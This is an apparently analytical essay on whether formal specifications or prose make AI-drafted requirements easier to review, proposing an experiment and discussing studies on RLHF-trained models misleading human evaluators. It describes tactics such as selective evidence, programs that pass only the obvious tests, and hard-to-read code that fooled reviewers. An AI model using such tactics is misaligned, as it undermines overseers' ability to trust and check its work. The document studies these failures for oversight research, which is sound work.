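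Safety standards often assume that stating requirements more formally reduces errors. Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, accept that people find errors when they formalise requirements, but point out that nobody had established why. The cause could be the precision of the notation, the act of rewriting, the expertise of the people who do it, the effort they spend or the tools they use. If the benefit comes from rewriting, a person who only reads a specification drafted by a model doesn't get that benefit.

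### A design that would settle the question

Habli and Rae propose varying each of their five factors and counting the problems people find. They also suggest that a supporter of each explanation agree in advance that the test is fair. An experiment on reviewing AI drafts could use both ideas.

Each reviewer would judge a series of small drafts, some faithful and some with a single fault, such as a missing clause or a wrong limit. Each draft would have a prose version and a formal version, and any fault would appear in both. A reviewer would see only one version of each draft, because finding a fault in one would reveal it in the other, but would read both prose and formal drafts over the series. Reviewers would learn the intent from demonstrations and by asking a customer questions, because a written requirement would favour prose by letting them compare two English texts.

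Half of the reviewers would also have a tool for trying examples. The tool would run a formal specification on each example, while for a prose draft a model would assess the same example. Without this condition, the experiment would test the notation but not what a machine can do with it.

To measure persuasion, the researchers would produce many presentations of each faulty draft without changing the fault, then keep the one that a separate panel approved most often. These invented results show why they would need both kinds of draft.

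| False acceptance | First drafts | Drafts selected for approval | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Formal specification | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

Here the formal specification is harder to judge when nobody is selecting for approval, but it is also harder to make misleading. The researchers would need about 340 judgements in each of the four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting this 15-point difference between the increases at the usual 5% significance level. That would take roughly 115 people judging 12 faulty drafts each, and probably more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

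Reviewers should also have to show what they understood. *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?* (2017) put defects into prose descriptions of a system, then looked for their effects in the test cases that participants wrote from those descriptions. One defect called for an error message after a success, and a subtler one suggested that a strictly manual check ran automatically. Asking reviewers for test cases would reveal those who approved a faulty draft because they had corrected it in their heads.

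### Evidence from answers and programs

Without a direct comparison of specifications and prose, the best-known evidence on persuasive prose is still a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, which used small models that are now long out of date. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. A model had chosen one answer and argued for it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

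This table shows how often people accepted wrong output. Each row compares the two versions of a model on questions that both got wrong.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a scorer trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general scorer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, wrong output misled people far less often.

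In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later disputed the reading results. They examined the code and found that the training process had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The scorer was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

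Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general scorer, full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. When they put the shortened passages back, the newer model learned little but didn't reproduce that pattern, so the missing text can't fully explain it. They didn't repeat the part of the experiment with human reviewers.

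Wen and colleagues replied that cutting text short is common in training, and that people with little time can't check long sources either. That seems true of some real reviews, but it narrows the finding. The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, and better evidence of what can happen when the scorer can't check the answer. A reviewer who approves a formal specification without being able to read it is in much the same position as that scorer.

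The programming result has held up better under criticism, and it is also the closer parallel to specifications. The training also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect. The researchers had noticed that reviewers relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest. The trained model then wrote incorrect programs that passed every test its reviewers thought of and were harder to read. Two tests are a very weak specification, and the reviewers' own tests were weak in similar ways.

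Other papers mostly build on the 2024 results without replicating them. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses them to support a theory of sudden changes in behaviour during training. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), however, whether RLHF increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts, depends on biases in the human comparisons used for training. If the people who rate specifications reward accuracy, training on their ratings need not make drafts more misleading.

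In the table, false acceptance was lower for programs than for prose and rose less. But the two tasks had different reviewers, models, scorers and time limits, and only the programmers could run anything, so the comparison doesn't establish that programs are safer to judge.

### Evidence from opinions and donations

The more recent *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on current models with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to a model gave about 15p more on average than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

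The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

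These results don't measure false acceptance, because a policy opinion has no correct answer to check it against. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade. A technical reviewer can run a test, consult a colleague or refuse to decide. The results still suggest that relying on a model's long explanation of a specification is risky, because readers may count its claims as evidence without checking them.

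The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but such fading would help little in technical review, because an approval takes effect at once and the program may be in use long before the reviewer reconsiders.

### The two forms compared

A rule for the booking website mentioned earlier shows how the forms differ. In prose, it might read: "Cancellation is free up to 24 hours before the booking starts." A formal version is

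for every booking b and cancellation time t, t ≤ start(b) − 24 hours ⇒ fee(b, t) = 0.

The formula has the advantage of a fixed meaning. Suppose a booking starts at 2 p.m. on the Sunday when British clocks go forward, and the customer cancels at 2 p.m. on Saturday, only 23 hours earlier. Readers of the sentence could disagree about whether the customer owes a fee and never discover that they disagree. If the formula measures elapsed time, it doesn't guarantee this customer a free cancellation. That may be the wrong policy, but it is definite enough for someone to object to.

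A formula is also easier to **test on an example**. A machine can check that this one permits a fee of either £0 or £2,000 for a cancellation two hours before the start. Someone reading the sentence can consider the same case, but must rely on their own interpretation.

Neither version sets a fee for late cancellations. The words "up to" suggest that one exists, and a reader who knows how bookings work will probably assume so in either form. Bugrara notes that people usually specify formally only the properties that seem worth the effort, so a gap needn't look suspicious. For a reader without tools, prose may be safer. A developer working from the sentence would probably ask about a late fee or add one, whereas a verifier would accept a program that never charged anyone. The formula has an advantage only when someone uses a tool to look for gaps.

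Business rules are usually shorter in prose, because a sentence about bookings can rely on what readers already know, while the formal version must define "start" and "fee" somewhere. A mathematical property may be shorter as a formula. Formal specifications are slightly harder to pad, because every extra clause in the postcondition needs a proof. This is a weak restraint, though, since trivially true clauses are easy to prove.

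Prose clearly takes less training to judge than a formal specification. A hotel manager could spot a mistake in a rule written as a sentence but might be unable to read the same rule as a formula. *Attempto* (1996) proposed controlled English as a compromise, with software that repeats each sentence back to the writer in a standard form. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026) reviews many later versions of the idea. Controlled English would let the manager read a rule with a fixed meaning, but familiar words could still lead a reader to assume things the rule doesn't state.

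A formal specification leaves little room for emotional or social appeal. A model can write "our fair and guest-friendly policy, which the legal team supports" in prose, but in a specification such phrases can appear only in names and comments. This advantage may be smaller than it seems, because Hackenburg and colleagues' models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders and still persuaded more people. If the number of claims matters more than their tone, a long list of true but unimportant clauses could also persuade reviewers.

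### Understanding, finding faults and misleading

Comparing specifications with prose raises three questions that can have different answers, though people often treat them as one: whether a specification is easier to understand, whether its faults are easier to find, and whether it is harder to write one that misleads. For example, users of PICK found faults in patterns they never had to read, while readers can understand the sorting clause easily and still miss its fault.

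For most people, a formal specification is harder to understand. Training narrows the gap, and controlled English may narrow it further.

How easily a reviewer finds a fault depends on the kind of fault and the tools available. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) found that errors in AI-written specifications could be traced to particular named properties, so a reviewer can discuss one property without rereading everything. This helps least with omissions, which have no property to point to. Models asked whether a specification contained any error were useful for flagging suspicious specifications but unreliable as final judges.

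The third question has the least direct evidence, but the ways Wen and colleagues' models misled people suggest a partial answer. The right-hand column is inferred from how verifiers work.

| What misled reviewers | Whether it would work in a verified specification |
|---|---|
| Invented evidence | Mostly blocked, because a false claim about the program fails verification |
| Carefully selected evidence | Yes, by proving the reassuring properties and omitting the others |
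| Subtle errors in reasoning | Blocked in the proof, but not in the step from intent to specification |
| Programs that pass the obvious tests | Yes, with a specification that is right in ordinary cases and weak in rare ones |
| Code that is hard to read | Yes, with nested definitions |

In prose, a model can write that late cancellations incur a fee even if the program charges nothing. If it makes the same claim in a postcondition, the proof will fail unless the precondition excludes those cases or the assumptions contradict each other. So verification makes it much harder to state something false, but leaving something out is almost as easy as before. This is an improvement for reviewers who can read the notation and try examples. Reviewers who can do neither could have questioned the prose, but they have to take the specification on trust.

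### When reviewers read the summary instead

If a hurried reviewer reads only the drafting model's explanation of the formula, the decision still depends on prose, but the formula makes it look rigorous.

Some indirect evidence supports this worry. Participants in the capture-the-flag game preferred English to formulas, and the students in the 2024 experiment resorted to their own simple tests when programs were hard to read. But nobody appears to have recorded what reviewers read when given both a formula and a summary.

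The formula can still help because it gives people something to check the summary against. Suppose the summary of the booking rule adds that customers who cancel late pay a fee. In formal terms, the claim is

t > start(b) − 24 hours ⇒ fee(b, t) > 0.

A solver can test whether the summary's claim follows from the specification. It doesn't, and the solver can give a counterexample in which a cancellation two hours before the start has a fee of £0. The reviewer doesn't need to read either formula to see that the summary overstates the specification.

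This works only if somebody translates the summary's claims correctly and runs the check, and the drafting model shouldn't do the translating. The check also can't detect a problem that the summary doesn't mention. A summary produced by fixed rules avoids the translation step, but it can be as long as the formula.

The experiment described above could measure how much the formula protects reviewers. One group would receive a misleading summary alone, a second would receive the same summary with the formula, and a third would receive the summary, the formula and an automatic check. If the first two groups approved equally often, the formula would have made no difference, and any protection would have to come from the check.
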